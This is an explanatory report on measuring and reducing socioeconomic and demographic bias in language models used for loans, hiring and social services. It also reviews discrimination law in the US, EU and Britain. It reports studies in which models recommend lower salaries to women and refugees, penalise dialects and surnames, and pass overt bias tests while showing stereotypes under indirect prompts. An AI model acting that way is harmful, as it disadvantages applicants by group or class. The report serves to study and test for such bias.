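# Reducing Bias in Language Models Before They Are Used in Lending, Hiring and Social Services

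## How language models are used to decide about people

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes replies to the text it is given. Most people know these programs as chatbots, but organisations also use them to process documents about people. A bank can use a model to assess a loan file, an employer to sort résumés, and a benefits office to summarise a claim for a caseworker. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), a study of bias in more than one language, lists government agencies, financial organisations and human resource departments among the users. The model assists with the decision in some of these uses and makes it in others.

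Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats people that the purpose of the decision does not justify. A model that misreads one applicant's salary has made a mistake, which becomes a bias if it keeps happening to applicants from one part of town. Much of the research concerns stereotypes, which are fixed associations between a group and a trait, regardless of the individual. A socioeconomic stereotype links a group with poverty or wealth, or leads a model to judge people by signs of their class, such as their address or how they write.

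Researchers look for bias both in the model and in its decisions. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) asked several models "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. A tendency to choose either answer is intrinsic bias, which lies in the model's own associations and can be measured without a real task. If a lender then uses the model to approve loans and it puts women with sound applications at a disadvantage, that is extrinsic bias, a bias in the decisions themselves. Findings differ on how reliably intrinsic bias leads to extrinsic bias.

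Responsibility usually falls on more than one organisation. The developer builds the model or a product on top of it, and the deployer is the bank, employer or agency that uses it in decisions about people.

### From file to decision

Hiring systems are the best documented, so a résumé makes a good example. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes the parts of a résumé screener and tests four models on 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs in India. One belongs to an invented backend software engineer.

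Before applications arrive, the employer lists the job's requirements, in this example backend experience and three technical skills. It also sets the rules for turning an assessment into a decision and decides who may grant exceptions. When a résumé arrives, software extracts its text. Some systems split the work further. *AI Hiring with LLMs* (Lo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which separate components extract the résumé's contents, evaluate them, summarise them and format a score. The evaluating component can also look up outside material, including university rankings and the company's own criteria.

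The software then combines an instruction, details of the job and the résumé into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The instruction can be very short. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an experiment on fourteen models, it tells the model to act as a hiring manager and reply with one word, "yes" if the candidate should get a phone screen or "no" if not.

Roy and colleagues compared prompts for six kinds of answer: a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. When they removed three required qualifications from the engineer's résumé, the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When the prompt called for a yes or no, the same model shortlisted both versions in every run, so an employer using that prompt would have had no sign that qualifications were missing.

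Finally, the organization applies a rule to the output or gives it to a person who decides. For example, an employer might advance every applicant who scores 70 or more, or a recruiter might read the model's summary and then decide whether to open the résumé.

When there are many applicants, a system often ranks them before any of this happens. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) based their test system on interviews with several companies that use language models in hiring. An embedding model converts each résumé and the job advertisement into lists of numbers, which the system compares to measure how similar the texts are. The system keeps the few closest résumés, and a language model summarises them for the recruiter. The other applicants are excluded before anyone reads their résumés.

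Loan files and benefit claims can be handled the same way. A language model can also serve as what Arzaghi and colleagues call a feature extractor. The model turns a file into numbers, and a separate statistical program combines them with other data to make the prediction, so the loan officer may never see any text that the model wrote.

### Where bias can enter

Bias can first enter a model through its training text, which the developer chooses. The model picks up the associations in that text, including the unfair ones. Doan, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained*, describe a test in which ChatGPT wrote recommendation letters for two invented people, Kelly and Joseph. It described Kelly as "warm and amiable" and Joseph as a "natural leader and role model". An organization that deploys a model cannot change what the model learned from its training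 text, though it can choose a different model. Often it cannot inspect the model either, because developers of closed models keep the internals private. Outsiders have to test these models by varying the prompt and comparing the replies.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and whoever picks the examples controls what the model is taught. Developers fine-tune a model to shape its general behaviour, and a deployer may do it again for a particular task. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own past lending decisions also teaches it whatever discrimination those decisions contained.

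The deployer, or the vendor that sold it the screening product, usually controls the prompt. An instruction to mark down gaps in employment sounds neutral but will count against people who left work to care for a relative. The order of the material also affects the result. When Roy and colleagues showed four models two résumés at a time, all four picked the stronger candidate more often if that résumé came second, and two picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when it came first. This defect is not itself a bias against any group, but it could become one if the software sorts applicants by surname.

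Applicants' documents can contain proxies, which are neutral-looking details that reveal a person's group or class without anyone asking for it. A postcode is the standard example, but a first name, a school or a sports club can also be a proxy. Deleting the protected detail therefore achieves less than people expect. Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, demonstrates this with a simulation in which ZIP code, the American postcode, tracks both race and the outcome. A model without a race column can still produce different predictions for different races. Several weak clues together can also identify a group that no single clue would reveal.

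Free text makes the problem worse because its wording can hint at the writer's race, gender or age. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that such signs in a user's writing shifted models' answers about government benefits and salaries, among other subjects. The study looked at people asking a model questions, not at formal applications, but a benefit claim in the claimant's own words contains the same sort of clue. Other people's words about the applicant matter too. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that models made different medical decisions when clinical notes contained stigmatising language than when the notes were neutral. Such language in a caseworker's file could plausibly have the same effect, although the study tested only clinical cases. The deployer does not write these documents, but it decides which ones to request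 and what to remove before the model receives them.

The deployer also chooses the cut-off score. Roy and colleagues calculated the cut-off that best matched each of their four models' own yes-or-no answers. It was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the other two. A candidate who scores 60 would pass with a cut-off of 53 but fail with one of 73, so an employer that switches models and keeps its old cut-off changes its hiring policy, perhaps without noticing.

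The reviewer, whom the deployer employs and trains, comes last. Roy and colleagues cite a résumé-screening experiment in which a model's biased recommendations altered reviewers' decisions. This weakens the case for presenting the human reviewer as the safeguard, as organisations often do.

Because control is split in this way, a developer cannot vouch for a bank's use of its model by testing the model alone. The developer does not know the bank's prompt or cut-off, and the bank cannot see the text the model was trained on. Roy and colleagues therefore treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system.

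### Two kinds of discrimination

Only some unfair differences are unlawful. The law forbids discrimination based on certain traits, such as race or sex, which are called protected characteristics. American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and its terms for them are now used well beyond the United States. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms one protected group more than another without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it.

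The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) illustrates disparate impact with a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. The rule does not mention sex, yet it excludes far more women than men. The employer then has to justify the rule, perhaps by arguing that workers must reach the top shelves. Even if the employer does so, the applicants can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, such as buying step stools, that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

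Both kinds can occur in a language-model system. Telling the model in a prompt to mark down applicants of one religion is disparate treatment. A preference for short commutes applies to everyone equally, but it may still shut out most members of a group that cannot afford to live near the office.

### The impact ratio and the counterfactual pair

The usual measure of disparate impact is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a screening system advances 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 210 of 1,000 from another. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.21 divided by 0.30, or 0.70.

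The common benchmark is the four-fifths rule, from 1978 hiring guidelines. The guidelines, as published by the US employment regulator, the EEOC (2024), generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The system in the example falls below 0.8, but would have just reached it if 240 people from the less-selected group had advanced.

The 0.8 line is a rule of thumb, and the EEOC guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. If 3 of 10 applicants advance from one group and 2 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.67, but it means little because one more person advancing would close the gap. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. If 300 of 1,000 applicants advance from one group and 250 of 1,000 from another, the ratio is 0.83, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The agencies also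 assess the selection process as a whole first, and if it passes, they will not usually pursue a single step in it. A screening model that favors one group can therefore escape attention if later interviews happen to even out the numbers.

The rule may soon lose its official status. The Justice Department has concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. The calculation would stay the same even if the guidelines were rescinded.

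An impact ratio shows a gap between groups but not its cause. To look for the cause, testers use a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of one application that differ only in a sign of the applicant's group or class. For example, they might submit a loan file twice with the same income, debt and payment history, changing only the applicant's name. If the bank approves scores of 65 or higher, and the model scores the file 71 under one name and 64 under the other, changing the name is enough to turn an approval into a rejection.

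One such pair proves little and can mislead a tester, because models' scores are erratic. Roy and colleagues swapped surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes for other surnames and found no statistically significant difference overall, though scores within individual pairs differed sharply. One model gave an IT résumé 55 points under a surname from the protected category and 78 under another surname. A different model, scoring a legal résumé, gave it 78 under the protected-category surname and 55 under the other.

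So a tester needs many pairs, and also a baseline. Seshadri and colleagues changed the names on the five top-ranked résumés for each job to signal a different gender or race. On average, nearly 46% of those résumés fell out of the top five. But the rankings were sometimes about as sensitive to changes with no demographic meaning, such as a few typing errors or another name from the same group, so some of the movement reflected a general sensitivity to small edits. To isolate the effect of race or gender, a tester has to compare the effect of changing the group a name signals with the effect of a meaningless edit, and then check whether the changes favour one group more often than the other.

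A counterfactual pair can also miss bias, because both versions of the loan file carry the same postcode. A system that ignores names but penalises poor neighbourhoods can pass every name test and still have an impact ratio of 0.70. A good impact ratio doesn't rule out a penalty for certain names either, since a group whose files are stronger on average can be penalised and still advance at the same rate as other groups.

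### Equal selection rates or equal error rates

Neither measurement defines a fair result. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, and the four-fifths rule is in effect a loose version of it. Equalized odds requires equal error rates across groups. In lending, this means approving the same share of each group's applicants who would repay, and rejecting the same share of each group's applicants who would default.

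Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 600 in group A and 400 in group B would repay. A lender that approves exactly those who would repay makes no errors in either group, so it meets equalized odds. But it approves 60% of A and 40% of B, so it fails demographic parity. A lender that approves the 500 people in each group most likely to repay meets demographic parity, but it fails equalized odds because it refuses 100 people in A who would have repaid and none in B. Here, a lender could satisfy both only if its approvals were unrelated to repayment.

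The choice between equal selection rates and equal error rates is partly a moral question of whether the difference in repayment is itself a product of past unfairness. It is also a practical one, because a lender can calculate selection rates from any batch of test files, but to calculate error rates it must know who would have repaid, and it never finds that out about the people it refused. In hiring, people can disagree even about what counts as a correct decision on a résumé.

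A pre-deployment check means testing a system for bias, correcting any bias found, and deciding whether to deploy it, before it affects real applicants. Bias can enter at any stage from the training text to the reviewer's decision, so the first question is what the check has to cover. The others are which uses need it most, how the law can require it, and how an outsider can verify that someone did it properly.

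## Socioeconomic stereotypes in models and how they are measured

A socioeconomic stereotype can link a group with poverty, as when a model is more likely to complete a sentence about divorced women with "broke" than a sentence about married men. It can also bias a model against people identified as poor, as when the model must choose between two job candidates given only their class and picks the richer one. Researchers measure these two faults differently, and a model can have either without the other. It might associate widows with poverty but treat poor people fairly, or it might link no particular group with poverty and still rate anyone who mentions living in a trailer park lower.

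The two biases also harm different people. Associating women with poverty can harm a well-paid woman, because the model may treat her as poorer than she is. Bias against poor people harms anyone whose file shows or suggests that they have little money. If a model has both biases, they can compound, because it may infer that a woman is poor and then rate her lower for it.

A lender can reasonably count a low income against a large loan, because income affects the applicant's ability to repay. A model is stereotyping when it uses income to infer something that has little to do with it, such as honesty, or when it guesses an applicant's income even though the figure is already in the file.

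### Linking groups with poverty

*Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi, 2024) measured how strongly Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama 2 and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon associate groups with poverty. These models date from 2018 to 2023, so the figures are out of date, but the method is a clear example of how to measure intrinsic bias.

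The researchers drafted 50 sentences about money with ChatGPT and corrected them by hand. A typical one is "In the property market, these people are often seen as", followed by a blank. They varied the adverbs, tenses and word order and added paraphrases, which gave them 843 templates. Then they replaced "these people" with terms for sex, race, religion and marital status, combinations of these terms, and first names, which produced 956,805 sentences. For each sentence, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each of 18 words in the blank. Nine words suggest poverty, such as "broke", "needy" and "low-paid", and nine suggest wealth, such as "affluent", "loaded" and "well-paid".

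The main measure is the Poverty Association Ratio, or PAR:

PAR = P(poor) / (P(poor) + P(rich))

P(poor) is the total probability of the nine poverty words and P(rich) that of the nine wealth words. A ratio of 1 means that the model expects only poverty words, and 0 that it expects only wealth words. A second measure, the EquiLexi score, combines the ratio with coherence, which is the model's tendency to prefer a sensible word to an irrelevant one such as "apple":

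EquiLexi score = coherence × min(PAR, 1 − PAR) / 0.5

The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is meant to be better. In Falcon, "woman" had a ratio of 0.799 and "man" had a ratio of 0.465, and the model's coherence score on gender terms was 0.998. For "woman", the smaller of 0.799 and 1 − 0.799 is 0.201, so the score is 0.998 × 0.201 / 0.5, or about 0.40. For "man", it is 0.998 × 0.465 / 0.5, or about 0.93.

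The EquiLexi scores that Arzaghi and colleagues report are much lower than this arithmetic suggests. Falcon's score across all gender terms is 0.400, although its mean ratio of 0.601 would give about 0.80. They probably scored each sentence separately and then averaged the scores. For example, two sentences with ratios of 0.2 and 1.0 have a mean ratio of 0.6, which would score 0.8, but their individual scores of 0.4 and 0 average 0.2. The plain ratio is easier to interpret, because a low EquiLexi score can mean either that a group's sentences consistently lean towards poverty or that some lean towards it and others away from it.

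Falcon's highest and lowest ratios in each category were these:

| Words tested | Closest to poverty | Closest to wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and family role | woman, 0.799 | man, 0.465 |
| Race | Indigenous, 0.825 | White, 0.234 |
| Marital status | divorced, 0.757 | married, 0.349 |
| Religion | Muslim, 0.720 | Jewish, 0.415 |
| Marital status, race and sex combined | widowed Indigenous woman, 0.867 | common-law White man, 0.238 |

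Llama 2 had similar results, GPT-2 showed smaller gaps, and BERT showed almost none. BERT was also the worst of the four at choosing a sensible word, so its even results may reflect poor processing of the sentences rather than a lack of bias.

Averages can hide differences between groups. Falcon's mean ratio for all religions was 0.599, almost the same as its ratio for neutral phrases, because its opposite associations for Muslims and Jews offset each other. A tester who compared only women with men would likewise miss most of the variation, since "married White woman" had a ratio of only 0.311, well below that of "man". Arzaghi and colleagues conclude that combining traits amplifies the bias, which holds for many of their examples but not all. "Indigenous woman", at 0.826, barely differs from "Indigenous" alone.

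Loan files and résumés usually contain a name rather than a stated race or sex, so the results for names matter more in practice. Given 88 first names, Llama 2 identified the sex every time and the race, as white or non-white, 83% of the time. Falcon's poverty ratio rose from 0.436 for white men's names to 0.524 for non-white women's names. When the sentences stated race and sex outright, the ratio rose from 0.341 for white men to 0.677 for non-white women. The gap between the two groups was about a quarter as large when the sentences used names.

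### Why 0.5 should be the ideal

Both measures treat a ratio of 0.5 as perfect, on the reasoning that an unbiased model would assign equal probability to poverty words and wealth words. But Falcon's ratio was 0.596 for neutral phrases such as "these people", which name no demographic group. The formula gives these phrases a score of about 0.81 and "man" a score of 0.93, so "man" appears fairer than the neutral phrases even though it shifts Falcon's completions towards wealth.

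The neutral ratio would be 0.5 only if the two word lists were equally natural in these sentences, and nothing ensures that they are. "Affluent" and "prosperous", for example, are rarer than "poor" and "cheap". Replacing a few words on either list would change every ratio, including the neutral one. BERT's neutral ratio with the same lists was 0.457, on the other side of 0.5.

It makes more sense to measure from the neutral phrases, as Arzaghi and colleagues do when they discuss particular groups. Measured this way, "woman" lies 0.203 towards poverty in Falcon and "man" lies 0.131 towards wealth. However, the 17 phrases are not entirely neutral, because they include "those communities" and "these populations", which writers often use when discussing deprivation. The safest figure is the gap between two groups in the same sentences, which is 0.334 for "woman" and "man", because a tilt in the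 word lists or templates affects both groups.

### Judging people by their class

Testers of closed models rarely get the word probabilities that these ratios require, so they mostly ask the models questions and classify the answers. In *SocioEval*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used this method to test 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for class prejudice.

One study used 40 templates on eight themes, each requiring the model to choose between two people of different classes. In one template, an employer must immediately hire one of them for a client-facing job based on first impressions of their clothing. A negative version asks who should be turned away. The four classes (working, middle, upper-middle and upper) form six possible pairs, so the 40 templates produce 240 prompts. Two researchers labelled every answer as biased or unbiased and settled disagreements by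 discussion.

The bias rate ranged from 0.42% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (1 of 240 answers) to 33.75% for Mistral Small (81 of 240). Across all models, 25.13% of answers about lifestyle and living standards showed bias, compared with 2.31% on education and skills and 0.26% on crime. Models seem to have learned to disregard class when judging competence or criminality, but not when judging who looks presentable. An employer's request to rate candidates for "polish" is closer to the lifestyle prompts than to the education ones.

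Kumar and colleagues' results call for caution, partly because they work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI testing and so benefits when tests find problems. They also count a refusal as unbiased, and Anthropic's models, which had the lowest bias rates, refused more than 80% of the time. Refusing is sensible when a question offers only two class labels. But résumés rarely state anyone's class, and screening software needs a score, so a model's refusal rate is weak evidence of how it would treat an applicant with a warehouse job and an address in a cheap neighbourhood. Kumar and colleagues report that models gave biased answers, rather than refusing, when prompts included clues such as occupation and neighbourhood.

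The bias rate was highest, at 18.92%, between two neighbouring classes, upper and upper-middle. It was 10.58% between upper class and working class, the most distant pair. These results do not fit Kumar and colleagues' argument that bias is greatest between distant classes, where stereotypes are most pronounced. Models may choose between two people more often when neither seems disadvantaged, though the study did not test this. The overall rate counts a preference for either class as bias, so it does not show how often the bias went against the poorer person.

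### Salary advice and invented stories

Both tests described so far use artificial tasks, such as filling in blanks about divorced people. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, used a request that a real person might make. They asked four models what salary to request at a job interview in Denver, and varied the user's stated sex, ethnicity or migrant status. The jobs were junior and senior posts in five fields, and each model answered every version 30 times.

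Of 400 comparisons between two such users, 111 showed a statistically significant difference in the recommended salary, whereas about 20 would be expected by chance if the models treated the users alike. The models often recommended lower salaries to women than to men, and mostly lower ones to refugees than to expatriates. The researchers then combined the traits that had drawn the highest and lowest recommendations. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the models recommended a significantly higher salary to a "male Asian expatriate" than to a "female Hispanic refugee". Because the researchers chose these personas as extremes, this result shows the upper limit of the effect rather than its usual size.

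The salary figures matter because a woman who asks for less on a model's advice may well be paid less.

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) moved further from direct questions by having 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as a low income, and a situation, such as a job interview, and left the rest to the model. Three other models then extracted the character's age, education, job, religion and other traits from each story. An association between the specified trait and an extracted one counted if it was statistically significant and the extracted trait appeared at least twice as often as usual. To decide which associations were harmful, the researchers had 247 people in Britain rate them and used the median rating.

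All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and many of these concerned class. Le Jeune and colleagues report that every model gave characters on low incomes a basic education more than twice as often as usual, and 15 made unemployed characters homeless disproportionately often. Ten linked high incomes with being Jewish. Stories can therefore expose both kinds of socioeconomic stereotype: associations between certain groups and wealth or poverty, and associations between poor people and other traits.

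The researchers also asked the models to rate the same associations for harm. On average, models rated stereotypes about income, education and employment as less harmful than the human panel did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful. The differences were small, at most about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but they recurred in models from different developers. This is a reason not to rely on one language model to check another for class bias. The human panel was British and about 90% white, so it could have missed insults that only people elsewhere would recognise. Most of the researchers work for Giskard, another company that sells AI testing.

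### Dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) examines how models respond to a person's dialect, which can signal both race and class. It adapts the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts in African American English and standard American English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. In one setting the texts had the same meaning, for instance "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

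Twelve model versions, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the models gave much more positive descriptions, and those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were entirely positive. In hypothetical decisions, the models matched speakers of the dialect more often with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and less often with jobs that require a degree, such as professor or economist. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the result.

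GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained with human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to adjust its behaviour. Hofmann and colleagues found that this training widened the gap between the models' explicit statements and their associations with African American English. Reward models, the programs that often score answers in place of human raters during training, may be one reason. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that these programs frequently score standard English higher than African American English.

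A newer experiment suggests that the problem persists and that the layout of the prompt affects it. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three later models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models rated the standard English version more favourably even when they saw one tweet at a time. When they saw both together, the gap generally grew, by about half on average in DeepSeek-V3, though some other versions of Llama did not show this increase consistently. If a system ranks applicants against one another, a test that scores applications separately could therefore understate its bias.

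Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling the model the dialect often made the side-by-side bias worse, and they present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. However, the two experiments are not quite comparable. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, which a model trained to avoid racism could recognise as a sensitive question. Kondapally and colleagues named only the dialect, alongside a sample of it.

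### Passing direct tests and failing indirect ones

Other tests have found the same pattern as the dialect study, in which models answered overt questions well and disguised ones badly. Haq and Saldías describe work by Bai and colleagues in which GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard tests and largely refused to agree with stereotyped statements, but showed significant bias when the tests avoided blatant cues. Larger models tended to do worse. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used set of questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers, but it produced harmful associations in the *StereoTales* experiment, as did every other model tested.

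A model's class stereotypes can reverse depending on whether a prompt states a person's race or gives only a name. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to invent profiles of people. When the prompt stated race, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made Black people upper-class more often than any other group, though it refused every prompt about a White person or a Black man. When the prompt gave only a name, it made people with Black-sounding names lower-class more often than others. This second result rests on very few cases, six of 50 profiles (12%) compared with two of 50 (4%).

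Part of the contrast may come from differences between the tests. A search through 650,000 stories for links among 79 traits has far more chances to find an association than a fixed set of questions. Le Jeune and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but a count of 20 or 45 associations still has no obvious equivalent on a test with a pass mark. Sorokovikova and colleagues contrast their salary results with a knowledge test, on which assigning the model a persona made almost no difference. Only two of 720 comparisons showed a significant gap after correction. This contrast is loose because the knowledge test measured whether a model answers physics questions worse when told it is a woman. A model could score equally well as either sex and still give stereotyped answers about women and money.

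Models often pass direct tests of class bias and fail indirect ones, but direct tests are still useful. SocioEval's questions mention class explicitly, and Mistral's models still gave biased answers more than a quarter of the time. Failing a direct test reveals a real problem, while a model that passes may only have learned to recognise the question. Indirect tests are usually more relevant to banks and employers, because real applications contain proxies for class and seldom state it. However, indirect tests don't measure decisions either, and they don't show whether removing the associations they find would change those decisions.

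### The objection that the association is accurate

Some people would say that none of this is bias. They would argue that if women earn less than men on average, a model that links women with lower incomes has learned a fact, and removing that link would make the model less accurate.

This argument is too strong as a defence of the models tested. Falcon's ratio of 0.799 is not an estimate of the share of women who are poor, and nobody calibrated it against income data. Many of the templates are also about how people "are often seen", so a model could complete them correctly by reporting other people's prejudices. The models' results also conflict, so at least one model has not learned an accurate statistic. Falcon linked women with poverty more than men, whereas GPT-4o mini, in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, described 29.4% of people with male names as lower-class but only 23.0%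 of those with female names. GPT-4o mini's figure for men was close to the real share, but its figure for women was significantly too low.

Suppose, though, that a model had learned the averages perfectly. Whether it should use them depends on what else it knows about the applicant.

Suppose a woman and a man apply for the same loan, each with an income of $40,000 that the bank has checked against payslips. Women in their town may earn less on average, but that average adds nothing to what the bank knows about either applicant's income. If the model scores the woman lower because it associates women with poverty, it is replacing a known figure with a worse guess. Sex might predict something other than present income, such as savings or the risk of losing a job, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence, and the bank can usually ask about savings directly.

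Now suppose the bank knows neither income, and that 30 in 100 women who apply and 20 in 100 men earn less than its minimum. The objection is right that the group average carries information here, since a bank that knows only an applicant's sex will predict better with 30% for women and 20% for men than with 25% for everyone. But if the bank therefore refuses women and accepts men, then for every 100 applicants of each sex it turns away 70 women who meet its minimum and accepts 20 men who do not. Asking for a payslip would avoid both mistakes. The law may forbid inferences from sex or race however accurate they are, and whether class has similar protection is a separate legal question.

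Language models can also do harm by repeating statistical averages when they aren't being used to make decisions. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that low income and limited schooling may well be correlated, but that repeatedly portraying poor characters as uneducated still reinforces a stigma. Advising women to ask for lower salaries because women earn less has a more concrete effect, since it helps keep their pay lower.

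The association can also favor the group linked with poverty. In a benefits office, where claimants have to show need, a model that associates women with poverty might overrate the credibility of a woman's account of hardship. It could also rate the claim of a married White man who has lost everything as doubtful, because it associates people like him with wealth.

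## What the law counts as discrimination

It can be legal to deny someone a loan or a job because a model scored them lower for being poor. Few anti-discrimination laws protect class directly. Most apply only when penalizing poverty also disadvantages a group they do protect, such as women or Black applicants. In the United States, people bring such claims mainly under the doctrine of disparate impact, which federal agencies largely abandoned in 2025 and 2026.

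### How a disparate impact claim runs

The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. A power company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black people, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful. Congress later wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) recounts.

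*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps that a claim now has, although this opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel is otherwise hostile to the doctrine. Suppose the screening system that advances 30% of one group and 21% of another deducts points for a long commute. A rejected applicant must first show that a particular practice caused the gap. If rerunning the same applications without the deduction raised the second group's rate to, say, 29%, that would be good evidence. The employer must then show that the deduction is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", perhaps with records that link long commutes to missed shifts. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap, such as asking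 candidates whether they can reliably start at eight.

It is difficult to attribute the gap to one practice when a language model reads a whole résumé and returns a single number. Under Title VII, a court may treat the decision process as one practice if the applicant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. An employer may argue that they can be separated, because it can usually rerun its own system with a detail removed. The applicant usually has no way to run the system.

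A single applicant can make a disparate treatment claim, without showing a gap between groups, by proving that race or another protected characteristic was the reason for the decision. Business necessity is no defence. A counterfactual pair comes close to such proof because it shows what the decision would have been if the applicant had a different name. The Office of Legal Counsel reads "because of" in Title VII as a test of whether the outcome would have been different without the protected characteristic. But American courts generally look for intent by the employer, and it is unsettled whether they would find it in the behaviour of a model that nobody told to discriminate.

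### Indirect discrimination in the EU and Britain

Indirect discrimination is the EU and British counterpart of disparate impact. Under the EU's equality directives and Britain's Equality Act 2010, an organisation may not apply a neutral "provision, criterion or practice" that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless it can show that doing so is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

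Claimants have an easier task than in America. They do not have to find a better alternative, because the organisation must prove proportionality, which is hard to do when there is an obvious, less harmful option. The employer with the commute penalty would have to explain why it did not ask about start times instead. There is no four-fifths rule, and claimants can sometimes show a disadvantage without statistics.

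Direct discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate treatment, is also easier to apply to software because it does not require a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people of pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords held that the council had discriminated against a 61-year-old man, although it meant only to help pensioners. On that reasoning, an employer whose model scores a résumé lower because the name signals a race could be liable without intending to discriminate. British law offers no justification defence for direct race discrimination.

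### The federal retreat in the United States

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, directs federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance and regulations and to give low priority to enforcing it. The Justice Department quotes the order's claim that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. The order binds agencies, but it cannot repeal a statute and does not stop a private person or a state from suing.

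In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which forbids discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. This affects social services because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to the agencies. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August 2026. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the commission argued such cases exceed its authority and in effect force companies to make decisions based on race.

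In lending, the change came through an amendment to Regulation B, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, published it on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised an "effects test", the lending version of disparate impact. Under the new text, the Act does not provide for one. Neutral criteria remain unlawful if a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to favour or harm a group, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. A lender that chooses postcodes to avoid Black borrowers therefore still breaks the law, but under the Bureau's reading it does not if its model selects the same postcodes without the lender intending it.

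The rule governs how the Bureau applies the Act to lenders, but judges decide what the Act means. A borrower can still bring a disparate impact claim under the Act, but must persuade a court that the Bureau is wrong. A borrower who does may get little, because the Act protects lenders who follow a Bureau rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

The National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for borrowers, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Act's text "definitively supports" disparate impact. That seems too confident, because the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits but lacks the phrases about adverse effects that the Supreme Court relied on for employment and housing. The better evidence is in the congressional committee reports, which endorsed the *Griggs* approach for credit, and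 in fifty years of regulators reading the Act that way.

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so mortgage applicants can still use that statute, even though the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on the subject. Applicants for car loans and credit cards depend on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. Maryland added discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026.

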